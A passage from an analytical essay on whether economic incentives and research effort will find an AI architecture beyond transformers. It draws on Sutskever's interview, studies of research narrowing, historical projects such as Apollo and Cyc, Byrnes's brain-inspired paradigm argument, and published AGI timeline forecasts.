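The prices investors already pay for AI companies also put pressure on those companies to make large profits. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion and eventually want $50 billion a year in profit. If each subscriber to its chatbot brings in $48 of profit a year, it needs more than a billion subscribers. The company would earn the money faster by selling a model that does people's jobs, but a model that replaces an employee has to learn on the job from a few examples, and current models are bad at that. If LLMs can't get better at it, a company that has promised its investors to replace labour has a strong reason to move beyond LLMs.

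This argument assumes that companies can't do well without AGI. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever predicted that today's methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought companies that stalled could still earn "a stupendous revenue", but perhaps not much profit, because they would struggle to differentiate their products. A company in that position might spend years competing on price and features before it risked a new design.

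Startups have no customers to keep happy and can't outspend Google on chips, so an unusual idea is often their best chance. Sutskever told Patel that his company, Safe Superintelligence, is closer to its larger rivals in research computing than their fundraising suggests, because those rivals spend so much on serving customers and developing product features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides its computing among many projects.

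Sutskever also argued that proving a new idea takes little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equated to about two of today's. Patel pointed out that the transformer won people over only as it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

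If scaling stalls, even the large companies might start searching for new architectures. Alexander's version of the argument depends on this, and Sutskever describes a partial precedent: a shift from scaling up pretraining, which will eventually run out of data, to scaling up reinforcement learning. He says companies may now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, although his source is "what people say on Twitter". Companies can evidently move money to a new method quite fast, but in this case the method was a new stage of training for the same transformer. They will probably try many changes of that kind before they replace the transformer itself.

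### A firm's choice between scaling and search

Suppose a dollar spent on scaling almost surely returns $1.30. A dollar spent on searching for a new architecture has a 1 percent chance of returning $200 and otherwise returns nothing. On average, the search is worth $2.00 to the industry. But if rivals copy the discovery and the firm that made it keeps only a quarter of the value, the search is worth $0.50 to that firm. So the firm scales, even though searching would create more value overall.

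It would prefer search to scaling only if it could keep more than 65 percent of the $2.00 in value ($1.30), or if the return on scaling fell below $0.50.

Even then, the firm might not search for new architectures. If searching earns back only $0.50 per dollar spent, the firm could keep its cash or return it to shareholders instead.

| Share of the value the firm keeps | Return on $1 of search | Best choice if scaling returns $1.30 | Best choice if scaling returns $0.80 |
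|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.50 | Scale | Keep the cash |
| 60% | $1.20 | Scale | Search |
| 70% | $1.40 | Search | Search |

A stall in scaling therefore leads firms to spend more on finding new architectures only if they expect to keep more than half the value of what they find. Alexander's argument also depends on this assumption, because without it a stall could just as well lead to smaller budgets.

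The example makes search look worse than it is, because it treats all ideas as equally promising. A firm that keeps a quarter of the value should still fund any idea with more than a 2.6 percent chance of success, since a quarter of $200 is $50 and 2.6 percent of that is $1.30. This may be why large companies pay for some architecture research while they spend far more on data centres.

Nobody knows the real odds of success. An investor who puts them at 6 percent expects to get back $3.00 for each dollar invested, even if they receive only a quarter of the value. A search can go ahead if a few rich investors are optimistic about it, whatever everyone else thinks. The argument from incentives doesn't depend on these investors having good judgment, and some of them will be wrong and lose everything.

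### How much of the value a discoverer keeps

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economic reasons why an industry may settle on one design too early. It cites Kenneth Arrow's observation that new knowledge costs a lot to produce but very little to reproduce, and uses this to explain why large firms have an advantage once a design exists. The low cost of reproduction also means that a rival can use an idea without paying for the failures that came before it.

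For example, Google's researchers published the transformer design, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Google has also earned a great deal from transformers, but far less than their full value.

Sutskever told Patel that so far, after one company has made an advance, others have eventually produced something similar and competition has pushed prices down. He expects the next advance to spread in much the same way. Rivals might not need to see how the new system worked, because once they saw a product that learned as people do, they would know it was possible and try to work out how.

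Patel suggested that AGI could be different because, if copies of one model worked in every kind of job and pooled what they learned, the first company to have such a model could extend its lead every month. Sutskever called the argument valid but expected companies to specialize instead, because a firm that had spent a fortune teaching its AI litigation would be hard to catch and others would pick another field. He admitted that this was an intuition. If Patel is right, the discoverer might keep well over 65 percent of the value, and searching for new architectures could be the better investment even while scaling still works.

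Secrecy also makes searching for new ideas more profitable for each company, but it makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's half-finished work. Sutskever, for example, said he had many opinions about why people learn so much better than models, but wouldn't share them because researchers no longer discuss all their ideas freely.

A startup can also sell itself before anyone copies it. Sutskever says Meta offered to buy Safe Superintelligence, even though it had no product on sale. He refused, but such offers let a founder profit from a promising idea long before it replaces anything. An established company gains less from the same idea because some of the new revenue would replace its existing revenue. If it earns $40 billion a year from transformers and a new design would bring in $100 billion instead, it gains $60 billion, whereas a startup would gain all $100 billion.

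### How the existing design keeps its lead

Klinger and colleagues also cite the organization theorist James March to support the view that companies tend to favour small improvements to an established design, which researchers call exploitation, over radical alternatives, which they call exploration. Exploitation usually produces results sooner, so a company that judges projects by recent results can abandon a better design before it matures.

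Suppose a new design gets 60 percent as much performance from each chip as the transformer, but a full team could improve it by 40 percent a year while the transformer improves by 20 percent. The new design would overtake the transformer after about 3.3 years, but it would still be 30 percent behind at the first annual review and 5 percent behind at the third. A manager who looked only at current performance would cancel it at any of the first three reviews.

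The rate of improvement also depends on how many people work on a design. If most researchers stay with the transformer and the new design improves by only 20 percent a year, it never catches up. A popular design attracts engineers, software and data, which improve it and make it more popular. Klinger and colleagues credit the economist Brian Arthur with arguing that this feedback can lock an industry into a design because of early luck, regardless of the design's merits. Lock-in can last a very long time, though electric cars show that it doesn't always.

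In the economist Daron Acemoglu's model of how researchers choose what to work on, as Klinger and colleagues describe it, researchers have strong reasons to work on the dominant technology even when society would be better off if some of them kept working on an alternative. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus get a similar result in their model, where firms whose discoveries build on each other race towards whatever pays soonest and neglect work with larger but later benefits.

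A third model, by Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, could support either side. In it, too many researchers crowd into the fields that everyone expects to be lucrative. While scaling is the fashionable field, alternatives get too few researchers. But if investors came to see new architectures as the next lucrative field, the same herding would produce too much search for them. The billion-dollar funding rounds for world-model startups may be an early sign of that.

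### Chips built for today's networks

One of the transformer's advantages is that it suits existing chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method for computing a network's gradients, by the 1960s, and combined it with image-recognition networks in 1989. But training deep networks requires huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, which the ordinary processors of the day did poorly. The popular programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, suited systems based on logical rules. A solution came by accident in the 2000s, when researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games and films. In 2012, Google used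 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

For decades, AI researchers had a valuable idea that they couldn't exploit. Demand for games, rather than demand for better AI, eventually produced the chips they needed.

Neural networks now have the hardware advantage. Hooker describes capsule networks, which aimed to recognize how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and other AI accelerators, which specialize in multiplying large grids of numbers. She cites estimates that a new generation of chips cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. It made economic sense only if customers would use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore favour networks that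 already have paying customers. Those development costs are small compared with what AI startups now raise, though a leading chip probably costs far more today. The delay may be the larger problem for a researcher with an untested idea.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to generative AI and suggests that specialized chips could lead the field to concentrate on transformers and neglect text diffusion. Text diffusion isn't a very good example, because diffusion language models such as LLaDA use transformers internally and rely on the same multiplications. Titans, V-JEPA 2 and the delta-rule memories in Kimi K3 also run on today's chips, so the hardware lottery does little to explain why companies haven't adopted most of the alternatives people discuss.

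How well a design runs on existing chips may explain why people talk about some alternative architectures and not others. A researcher whose design runs a hundred times too slowly can't test it properly and is unlikely to get a paper out of it, so few people hear of it. Such a design counts as a current technique, in the sense that matters for sufficiency, if two years of careful programming could make it run well on today's chips, but not if it needs an entirely new kind of chip. Even in the first case, somebody would have to pay for those two years before knowing whether the idea was any good.

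*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would create a market for those chips. This is much easier for a company like Google, which designs its own chips.

### Accounts from people who left

Three well-known researchers have described from experience why scaling is attractive. All three now lead companies that depend on people believing research has become too narrow, so their accounts warrant some skepticism.

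Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that adds data and compute knows it will get something, while paying researchers to come up with an idea may produce nothing. As a result, he said, everyone started doing the same thing, and now "there are more companies than ideas by quite a bit". His account fits the $1.30 example well. It also suits his company, Safe Superintelligence, whose investors are paying for the kind of research he says others neglect.

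Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer at Google and named it, said at a conference in October 2025 that the influx of money and talent had narrowed AI research. VentureBeat reports that he blamed investors who demand returns and researchers who struggle to stand out. People doing standard work have to assume that three or four other groups are doing nearly the same thing, so they rush their papers. He contrasted this with the transformer, which grew out of lunchtime conversations among people whose managers weren't pressing them for results.

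Jones is co-founder and chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that he says attracts talented people by giving them freedom. His complaint is therefore also a recruiting pitch, but he backs it with an example. One employee had an idea for a network with brain-like synchronization and thought that previous employers would have told him not to waste his time. Jones gave him a week to explore it, and the resulting "continuous thought machine" earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A week of one person's time costs little, so managers' attitudes would have been a bigger obstacle elsewhere than money. The spotlight is still far from showing that the design can compete with transformers.

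In an interview on the website of the Japanese banking group MUFG, he says transformers still have enormous value and points to major advances in coding agents. He also told the conference that if current technology were worse, more people would be looking for something better. This supports Alexander's expectation that a stall would set off a search, but it also implies that the search will stay small as long as transformers keep improving.

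When Jerry Tworek left OpenAI, he told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He gave three reasons for the difficulty in a podcast interview, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Companies have to keep showing strong results to hold on to users and justify the cost of their chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so no team clearly owns a project that falls between two of them. Researchers also earn so much that they don't want to risk their jobs on research that is unlikely to succeed.

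The last point is less obvious than the others, since someone who has already earned millions can fail and still be financially secure. How people are paid probably matters more than how much. OpenAI reportedly dropped the waiting period for new employees' shares, and The Decoder suggests this could encourage risk-taking, because employees would worry less about losing their shares.

Tworek also says that all the major labs are optimizing the same transformer technology. This is roughly true of their products, but Google's work on Titans and Hope shows that it isn't true of all their research. The three accounts also aren't fully independent. Tworek and Sutskever worked together at OpenAI, and Tworek quoted Sutskever's views in the interview. The Decoder reports that soon after leaving OpenAI, Tworek was looking for $500 million to $1 billion for his own company.

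The three men's careers are evidence against part of their complaint. Each wanted to do research that his former employer didn't favour or no longer favoured, and each found a company or investors willing to pay for it. Famous researchers can do this, but a graduate student with an equally good idea may not be able to.

### Whether research has become narrower

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure narrowing directly. They collected 1.84 million research papers, picked out those on AI, and used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. One of their measures of diversity, called Rao-Stirling, is

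D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, dᵢⱼ is how different those topics are, and the sum covers every pair of topics. If a field has two completely different topics (d = 1) of equal size, D is 0.25. If one of them grows to 90 percent of the field, D falls to 0.09. If the two are still equal but very similar, with d at 0.2, D is only 0.05.

On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising around 2017. The result held when the researchers changed how they identified AI papers and topics, and some versions showed a decline. This finding is weaker than a claim that research has narrowed, since a field can grow quickly while staying just as diverse.

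In random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, research involving private companies was also less diverse than other research. But when the analysis accounted for how much each organization published, the difference was statistically clear in only five of its 18 versions. The narrowest organizations included Google and Microsoft but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The pressure to follow the leading methods may therefore have as much to do with prestige as with profit.

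The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the years since and counts topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. The number of papers with "language model" among their keywords stayed below 340 a year through 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025. These papers' share of the total rose from under 4 percent to 19 percent in three years.

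But the conferences also grew so much that the number of papers without that keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025, even as language models took a larger share of researchers' attention. Some of those papers surely used transformers for something else. Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for early signs that a topic was about to surge, and flagged world models for 2026 to 2028. In an earlier test, only 27 percent of the topics they flagged surged, but that was twice the rate for topics in general.

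Some fields have shrunk. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared papers from 2022–2024 with papers from 2019–2021 and found that the five topics that declined most steeply were all in core machine learning, while vision topics and language models grew. One of the five was the training of deep networks, which is close to architecture research. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) also finds that some topics declined and suggests that the rise of deep learning overshadowed them. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

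*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI research is broadening. It studied 13,388 papers that readers of a popular website had recommended between May 2023 and April 2026, and measured their topic entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over more topics. Entropy stayed at around 7.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 240 topics.

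A flat line doesn't show broadening, though. A language model made up the topic labels freely, so two names for the same topic counted as two topics. The number of papers per month also more than tripled at its peak, which by itself tends to raise measured entropy. After Du and colleagues merged similar labels, the five largest topics covered 56 percent of the papers. More encouragingly, they found that papers with unusual combinations of topics got twice as many votes, which suggests that researchers like novelty when they see it.

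All these studies count topics, and a field can cover more topics while using fewer architectures. Du and colleagues found an example in image generation, where papers on diffusion models increasingly replaced an older network, the U-Net, with transformers. A count of topics would show steady interest in diffusion models but not the switch to a network that other fields already used. Published papers also leave out whatever companies keep secret, which probably includes some of their most serious attempts to replace the transformer.

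### How far money follows the prize

The evidence fits a weak version of the direction premise. Large companies have good reasons to keep scaling while it yields returns, and to look first for improvements that fit their existing models. Outside these companies, investors who are unusually optimistic, or who expect to sell their stakes early, fund more radical work. The potential reward from AGI attracts some money to the search for new architectures, but nothing suggests the amount is proportional to that reward, and the economic models give reasons to expect less.

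The stronger claim, that a stall in scaling would shift the industry's main budgets to new architectures, is still a forecast. The move to reinforcement learning suggests that companies can change direction quickly when a promising method is available. If none is, they might spend more on looking for one, but they might also cut costs and rely on revenue from their existing products.

Finding an architecture as important as the transformer might take only eight people and a few dozen chips, and investors already pay for far more search than that. But if it takes a hundred failed training runs at the largest scale, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for them while scaling still works.

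## Whether enough effort finds an architecture that exists

Investors already pay some researchers to look for new architectures. Their success depends on how hard the search is, which nobody knows. Bharath Ramsundar, whose company uses AI in chemistry, takes the optimistic view in Deep Forest's *15 Years to AGI?* that a problem becomes more solvable as the world puts more smart people and resources into it.

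Enough effort often finds an answer that exists, but knowing that it exists doesn't tell us how much effort is enough. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes. A computer can check a proposed pair in a moment, and a security company offered $200,000 for the primes until 2007, but nobody has published them. A prize changes only how many people try to find an answer, not how hard it is to find.

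### Putting numbers on an unknown difficulty

Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple way to reason about such cases. It assumes that a problem has some fixed difficulty, meaning the total resources at which somebody solves it. If we can't guess even the order of magnitude, we can treat every tenfold range as equally likely. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

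ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose finding the new architecture takes between 1 and 10,000 units of effort, where a unit might be a billion dollars, and researchers have spent 10 units without success. That rules out 1 to 10 and leaves three equally likely tenfold ranges. Doubling the total to 20 units gives a chance of finding it of ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10 percent. Raising the total tenfold, to 100 units, gives a 33 percent chance.

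Each further doubling of total effort adds the same 10 points, but the first takes 10 units and the last takes 5,000. The growth of budgets therefore matters more than their present size. If total effort doubles every two years, the search ends within 20 years. If researchers instead keep putting in 5 units a year, the average for the first two years of that scenario, the search could take almost 2,000 years.

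The result depends heavily on the assumed range. With an upper limit of 10 million units, a tenfold increase gives only 17 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the architecture exists. If we were 80 percent sure of that at the start, ten fruitless units of effort should lower our confidence to 75 percent, because a search for something that exists had a one-in-four chance of finding it by then. The chance that a tenfold increase in effort succeeds is then 25 percent, rather than the 33 percent we get by assuming the architecture exists. After 1,000 fruitless units we should be only 50 percent sure that it exists, so a long failure is evidence that current techniques are insufficient as well as that the right architecture is hard to find.

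A real search reveals more than whether it has succeeded yet, and that information can be encouraging or discouraging. Researchers who see steady progress can rule out the highest levels of difficulty. But Global Priorities Project warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, so that solving the other parts helps very little. If continual learning turned out to be that part, better planning, perception and tool use might bring AGI hardly any closer. More encouragingly, a slow but reliable method limits how much solving the problem can cost. Scaling would be such a method if today's designs could reach AGI with an affordable amount of compute.

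### How progress responds to more researchers

Economists have a standard equation for how research becomes progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of a technology, such as how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing. I is the research input, measured in people or money, and θ is a constant.

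The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. If β is 1, then once the technology is twice as good, a team of the same size improves it by half as large a percentage each year.

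If research input grows at a steady rate, the technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. With a ratio of 0.5, for example, research input that grows 20 percent a year eventually improves the technology by 10 percent a year. If research input stops growing, the technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort was rising substantially across many industries, products and firms while progress per researcher fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Similarly, Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) notes that in the US economy, the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity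 growth has risen and fallen only slightly.

The chip industry kept doubling density, although people sometimes take the growth in research this required as bad news for any ambitious search. Research effort grew 18-fold over about 45 years, or 6 to 7 percent a year, while density grew by about 35 percent a year. Each percent of growth in research therefore went with about 5 percent of growth in density. Companies could keep an old trend going for decades as long as they kept hiring.

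Economists also disagree about how to read such figures. Suppose crop yields rise by the same amount every year. The percentage gain shrinks as yields grow, so Bloom and colleagues would count ideas as getting harder to find. But constant effort still produced constant gains in crops, as noted in an essay published by the OECD. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* cites growing evidence against the pessimistic interpretation.

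### Whether AI research fits the pattern

Tamay Besiroglu compared the number of researchers publishing in different areas of machine learning in the years before ChatGPT with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision alone. According to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, progress did not visibly speed up as the number of researchers grew. The tests may partly explain this, because a program that already labels 95 percent of images correctly can't improve by another 10 percentage points.

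*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* reports decent evidence that the "burden of knowledge" is rising in AI, meaning newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute. It adds that more resources could make up for this.

Erdil and colleagues give reasons to distrust precise estimates for any field. A researcher studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and the first number can grow much faster than the second. Counting people also leaves out the computing used for experiments, which may matter as much in AI. Often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than a model with λ set to 0, in which effort makes no difference. Effort surely matters, but the data are too poor to show how much.

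A smooth equation also fits steady progress better than sudden jumps. Between 2013 and 2024, the developers of the chess program Stockfish released many small improvements, and the computing it needed for a given strength fell fairly steadily. The exception was 2020, when they added a neural network and its efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues therefore add random jumps to the equation. This describes the past better, but the estimated size and frequency of the jumps depend on very few events.

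The transformer was a jump of this kind for language models, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that it accounts for most of the efficiency gained since 2012. Its advantage also grew with compute, and *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, treats gains that grow with compute as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward. Projecting the search for a new architecture is even harder, because one great success in a decade gives almost no information about how long the next will take.

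### Five earlier searches

History offers some examples of what money does and doesn't buy.

| Project | Years | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1969–2012 | Little, for most of the period | Success, after 43 years |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | More than $400 million | Missed its main aims |
| Cyc | From 1984 | $200 million to $500 million | No general intelligence |
| Self-driving cars | From 2009 | About $100 billion by 2022 | Partial success, years late |
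| Apollo | 1961–1969 | About $25 billion | Success, on time |

**Neural networks** were a workable approach that most funders ignored. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute some simple functions. Deeper networks can, but interest collapsed, and money went mainly to programs that followed explicit rules. The US military's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, but only a small part of that went to neural networks. AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each, changed most researchers' minds in 2012.

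Better funding might have produced some of the ideas sooner, but it could hardly have brought the breakthrough decades earlier. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest computers of 1989, would have needed more than five years at its top speed, and AlexNet's training set of 1.2 million labeled photographs didn't exist then. Hardware held the field back for much of those 43 years, and today's researchers have plenty of it, at least for designs that suit existing chips.

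**Japan's Fifth Generation project** had the opposite problem. The government and the country's largest computer makers wanted machines that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. They chose to build parallel computers that ran programs written in formal logic. The researchers built working machines, but none that could hold a conversation, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted the new ones.

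**Cyc** was an American attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his team eventually entered millions of rules. Estimates of the cost range from $200 million over four decades to $500 million over one decade, the figure Sarma and colleagues give. In both projects, people recognized the potential reward and paid for the search, but they committed to one approach at the start and then spent years extending it. The startups of 2026, by contrast, disagree about what to try.

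**Self-driving cars** looked nearly finished early in their development. Google started its project in 2009, and by late 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to the technology within five years. The project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that the industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on them.

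Ordinary driving was easier to automate than rare situations, which took most of the time and money. Waymo still limits its cars to mapped areas and keeps people available to advise them remotely. An incentive worth hundreds of billions of dollars eventually produced self-driving cars, but it took more than a decade, and several large companies dropped out along the way.

**Apollo** is the favourite example of people who think that enough money solves anything. President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. By 1961, though, engineers already knew the relevant physics. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the rocket equation in 1903:

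change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

AI researchers have no equation that predicts from a design and a budget whether the result will be AGI. Rocket engineers, by contrast, could calculate how much fuel a spacecraft needs to leave Earth orbit for the Moon before they had built anything. The spacecraft has to gain about 3.1 kilometres a second of speed, and a hydrogen engine's exhaust moves at about 4.1, so the starting mass must be about 2.1 times the final mass. A little over half of the starting mass therefore has to be fuel.

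### Which case AGI resembles

If larger versions of today's models are enough for AGI, the closest comparison is the Apollo program, because developers know what to build but still have to fund it and make it run. Even then, the comparison is too favorable. Although developers can use scaling laws to predict a model's error, nobody knows what error AGI requires.

If AGI needs transformers with new training or better surrounding systems, developing it resembles developing self-driving cars. Impressive demonstrations come early, but reliability in unusual situations takes years longer than promised.

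If AGI needs a very different neural network, the years from 1969 to 2012 are the better guide. A workable approach can be known for decades without succeeding because something it needs is missing, and people may not know what that is.

If "current techniques" in the broadest sense includes any program that runs on today's hardware, history gives little guidance except that funders can choose badly. If current techniques were insufficient, the search would also look like the Fifth Generation and Cyc. People working on a hopeless approach still produce papers, prototypes and partial successes, so their funders may take a long time to notice that it is hopeless.

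All these comparisons have a serious weakness: anyone can choose a case to suit their conclusion, such as Apollo for optimism or Cyc for pessimism. We also sort the cases with hindsight. In 1983 plenty of experts regarded logic as the well-understood route and neural networks as the dead end, so a supporter of the Fifth Generation could have compared it to Apollo in good faith. The five cases are also famous, so they don't represent research projects in general. A fair test would fix the criteria first. It might take every technology that had a huge expected market and no working prototype, including fusion power, and count how many succeeded within 20 years.

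### A sudden discovery on existing hardware

Most forecasting models avoid these problems by treating new ideas as a smooth trend. In Davidson's model of compute requirements, for example, each FLOP achieves a little more every year as algorithms improve. Three estimates seem to justify this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes figures from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and Gundlach's team that imply the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

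Steven Byrnes, who wrote that post and *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks the trend may be real for LLMs but irrelevant to AGI. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack and that somebody will eventually discover.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same six layers, and he thinks it runs one general learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets with a brain design that has hardly changed since the Stone Age. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but none of the simulations based on them does anything impressive. To Byrnes, this shows that an important learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

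Byrnes argues that a reward doesn't determine when a discovery is made, so a valuable architecture could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but gives examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Writing in 2025, he also pointed to the Riemann Hypothesis, which had stayed unproven despite a million-dollar prize. If the proof reported in November 2026 is correct, the prize went unclaimed for 26 years before researchers had AI tools good enough to help. That supports his claim, though it also suggests that better research tools can determine when a discovery is made.

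He expects that a brain-like system could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the compute used to train 2022's LLMs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten Nvidia H100 chips could perform that much computation in 23 days. The largest training run with a published compute estimate used 25,000 times as much.

If Byrnes is right, the world already has far more computing power than the new design needs (a large "hardware overhang"), so nobody would have to wait for data centres. He thinks that getting from a system that does anything relevant to AGI to one far beyond human ability might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. In his view, most of the difficulty comes earlier, while the approach still looks useless next to LLMs.

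This is a problem for the argument from incentives, because investors have no reason to pick out a design that looks useless until shortly before it succeeds from all the others that look useless. Byrnes expects such approaches to struggle for attention and revenue until they can do something LLMs can't. AGI could still arrive this way, but that would depend more on luck and persistence than on the size of the reward.

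The first commenter on Byrnes's post makes a strong case for a more gradual arrival. Somebody will probably have a clumsy version of a new design before anyone has an efficient one, and companies will combine the clumsy version with LLMs. The commenter says the central ideas of modern LLMs would fit in a 30-page guide, yet turning them into today's models took years. Programs also took many years to go from competent to superhuman at chess and Go.

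The hardware overhang supports the commenter's argument. A company that can afford the largest published run could train a version 25,000 times less efficient than the one Byrnes imagines. If crude versions work at all, they will work first in a huge data centre and attract investment long before anyone can train one on a few chips. Existing hardware would then bring AGI forward but make it less of a surprise. Only a design with no half-working version would arrive without this warning, since extra chips don't help until someone has thought of the design.

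Byrnes expects the new paradigm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years" and stresses that nobody knows. Another commenter on the post sees no compelling reason to expect it within even five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found it. A brain theory that is 90 percent right may look no better than a wrong one, so decades of failure are weaker evidence than they seem. They are still evidence, though, and Byrnes's simple core would be easier to believe in if somebody had found a working piece of it.

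### Estimating the wait from past gaps

Alexander has a quick way to date a breakthrough without knowing what it is. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. The chance that the wait ends within t more years is

t / (T + t)

This resembles the difficulty calculation above, but uses years instead of money. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important successor within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25 percent chance within about five years and an even chance within about 16. He concludes that even people who think LLMs can't become AGI should take the next few years seriously.

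The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the wait for another advance like the transformer lasts more than 27 years, and the same chance that the wait for one like deep learning lasts more than 48. Alexander's list of landmarks includes a similarly long gap, between multilayer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of a successor by 1985. The successor took 34 more years to arrive, and under the rule the chance of waiting at least that long was only about one in five.

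He considers the estimate cautious because there are now far more AI researchers, and he notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat. Both points are reasonable. But the transformer wasn't AGI, and another discovery as important need not be either.

If AGI depends on a steady trend, five years of progress bring it five years closer. But if it depends on one discovery with a 5 percent chance each year, the median wait is 13.5 years today, and it will still be 13.5 years a decade from now if nobody has made the discovery. Impressive new LLMs would be little evidence of how much longer the discovery would take.

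### What the published dates assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is the most influential source of early dates for AGI. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that the group had moved its estimate for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and now expected superintelligence around 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with METR's estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

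The seven doublings from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a full working year would take a little over two years if each takes four months, and about four years if each takes seven. Autonomous coding is a narrower milestone than AGI, though, so a date forecast for one shouldn't be used for the other.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. The survey defines AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much stricter than doing most cognitive work at least as well as people.

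The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combining the two medians suggests about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, though this is a rough estimate because the medians may come from different people. On that estimate, AGI would become more likely than not somewhat after 2050.

The 16-year gap between 2034 and 2050 exists partly because the two groups are forecasting different events, and because one set of dates leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't come this century. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same definition can move survey answers by 10 to 15 years. They also note that the median date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart, a larger shift than one year of new evidence could explain.

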